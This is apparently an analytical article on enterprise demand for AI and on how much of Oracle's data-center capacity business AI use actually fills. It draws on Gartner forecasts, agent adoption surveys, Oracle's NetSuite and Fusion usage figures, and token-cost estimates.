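Total spending on AI is a poor guide to what businesses want. In January Gartner (2026) forecast that it would rise 44% in 2026, to $2.52 trillion. AI infrastructure accounts for $401 billion of the roughly $770 billion increase. The total includes Oracle's own servers, so it would rise just as much if cloud companies were building far too many data centers, at least until they stopped.

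Spending on AI models is a better measure of demand. In May, Gartner (2026) raised its growth forecasts to 47% for total spending and 110% for spending on models. The forecast for models is believable because OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in the year to the third quarter. In *Predictions 2026*, Forrester had expected businesses to postpone a quarter of their AI spending until 2027 because they were worried about returns. Some may have done so, but the others spent enough that any delays don't show in the totals.

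Part of the growth may come from poor control of costs. An agent can call a model many times to complete one task, and developers often charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Gartner lists unmanaged token costs among the common mistakes companies make with agents. In its March survey, only 44% of organizations had financial guardrails for AI, and only one in five data and AI leaders worried that uncertain costs would limit AI's value. Uncontrolled spending raises developers' revenue, which helps Oracle, but it could fall once finance departments start examining the bills.

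Businesses that get their money back from AI may end up with fewer but larger projects. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) found that Adobe, Salesforce and other early users were getting better results from fewer, more targeted agents. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) reported that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. Abandoning a project may not reduce total spending. A company that tries 20 ideas, drops 11 and uses the other nine every day will probably need more computing than it did during the trials.

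Reorganizing the work around the agents is the harder part. Only one in five senior managers and executives said their organization was prepared to redesign its processes so that agents could run them, according to CIO Dive's coverage of an August report by the consulting firm Deloitte. If good returns require that redesign, they may take years to spread, even if the models are already good enough.

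### AI use among Oracle's own customers

Oracle sells software to many of these businesses, so its figures are another way to check demand. In March Magouyrk said that customers wanted to connect the best models to their private data instead of training their own models. Gartner's findings fit this fairly well. Lovelock expected businesses in 2026 to buy AI most often from their "incumbent software provider," which for many large companies is Oracle. Gartner also lists poor data among the reasons agents disappoint.

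One Oracle product does almost exactly what Magouyrk described, connecting a company's NetSuite records to assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. More than 10,000 customers were using it by September, according to Stock Alarm. One of them, the personal care company Every Man Jack, estimated that it would save $350,000 and nearly 5,000 hours of work a year.

So Magouyrk seems to be right about what customers want, but they don't need Oracle's GPUs to get it. When a NetSuite customer asks Claude a question, the computing happens wherever Anthropic runs its model, which may be in another company's data center. Oracle benefits mainly by keeping a software customer.

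Use of AI inside Oracle's applications is growing quickly from a low level. In Q1 FY27 customers used the built-in AI features more than 150 million times, 42% more than in the previous quarter. They had about 2,300 agents in production, up 90%, and those agents ran 3.5 million times, nearly double the previous figure. Each agent therefore ran about as often as before, around 17 times a day.

Fusion, Oracle's main set of business applications, used 900 billion tokens in the quarter. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, those would cost $4.5 million. Even at five times that price, the total would be only 0.3% of Oracle's $7.4 billion of infrastructure revenue. If token use doubled every quarter, it would take about two years to reach $1 billion a quarter at the $5 price. Oracle's business customers are using AI, but their use of it in Oracle's applications fills very little of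 its data centers.

AI hasn't made Oracle's applications business grow faster either. Cloud applications revenue grew 13% in Q3 FY26 and 10% in Q1 FY27. Fusion grew 14% and Oracle's software for particular industries grew more than 20%. NetSuite grew more slowly, and Sicilia said its customers had been taking longer to decide. Oracle includes many AI features in its regular updates, so customers can use them much more without paying much more. That may help Oracle keep customers who would otherwise leave, which wouldn't show up as faster growth.

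AI may also shorten the time Oracle takes to install software it has already sold. Sicilia said that some complicated installations of its health software used to take many months, sometimes well over a year, and now take less than ten months. Some NetSuite installations went from ten months or more to a few weeks. Oracle can then recognize some of the revenue sooner. These are Oracle's own examples and probably among its best, but they describe a reduction in installation time that customers would notice.

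Oracle's other claim was that AI infrastructure brings in sales for the rest of the company. In September, when asked about growth in applications, Sicilia described the opposite effect, calling them a "wonderful lead generation business" for infrastructure because customers who like them go on to rent Oracle's cloud for other work. Both could be true, but if applications customers would have come to Oracle's cloud anyway, we can't credit their business to the AI data centers.

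Oracle's best evidence is its database business. Revenue from its databases in other companies' clouds grew 353% in the year to Q1 FY27 and the number of customers grew 180%, so average revenue per customer rose by about 60%. Kirk Materne of the investment bank Evercore ISI asked whether Oracle's new AI Data Platform, which prepares a company's data for agents to use, would increase sales of databases and infrastructure or bring in software revenue of its own. Sicilia answered, in effect, that it would do all three, but he gave no figures. The platform also works with other companies' databases, and customers can use it without renting a GPU cluster from Oracle.

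### How long can the data centers stay full?

Oracle's data centers can stay full for some time even while most businesses' AI projects disappoint. A project that eventually fails still uses computing power while it runs. AI developers also need GPUs to train new models, and they have signed contracts that last for years.

New customers can replace the ones who give up, but not indefinitely. Gartner found that 17% of organizations had already deployed agents and more than 60% expected to within two years. If they do, most of the companies that want to try agents will have done so by about 2028. After that, growth will have to come mainly from customers satisfied enough to spend more.

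We can estimate how much more by assuming that all of Gartner's deployments cost the same to run and that companies shut down the disappointing 55%. Spending on the rest would have to grow to 2.2 times its current level just to keep total spending flat. OpenAI's revenue has to grow almost fivefold to reach $240 billion, and growth on that scale would require spending on the remaining deployments to reach nearly 11 times its current level. This estimate is too pessimistic, because companies will fix some of the weak projects and start new ones, and many of OpenAI's customers are consumers. But it shows why a 45% success rate, which is fine while AI is new, would be more worrying once the largest bills are due.

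Data centers therefore seem likely to be full through 2027 even if business returns don't improve much. By 2029, full data centers would be hard to explain unless returns had improved or investors were still willing to cover very large losses. Returns may well improve because the models are getting better quickly, but we can't tell by how much from the surveys of 2025 and 2026.

Developers could also rescue weak projects by cutting prices. Suppose a bank spends $1 on a project, half of it on the AI model, and gets back 80 cents. A 40% cut in the model's price would let the bank break even. The developer would have to sell two thirds more computing to earn the same revenue, which would help keep Oracle's GPUs busy. But it would have less money to pay for each hour of GPU time, unless newer chips or more efficient models had lowered its costs by as much. Oracle could then have to accept lower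 rents when its contracts came up for renewal, even if its data centers were full.
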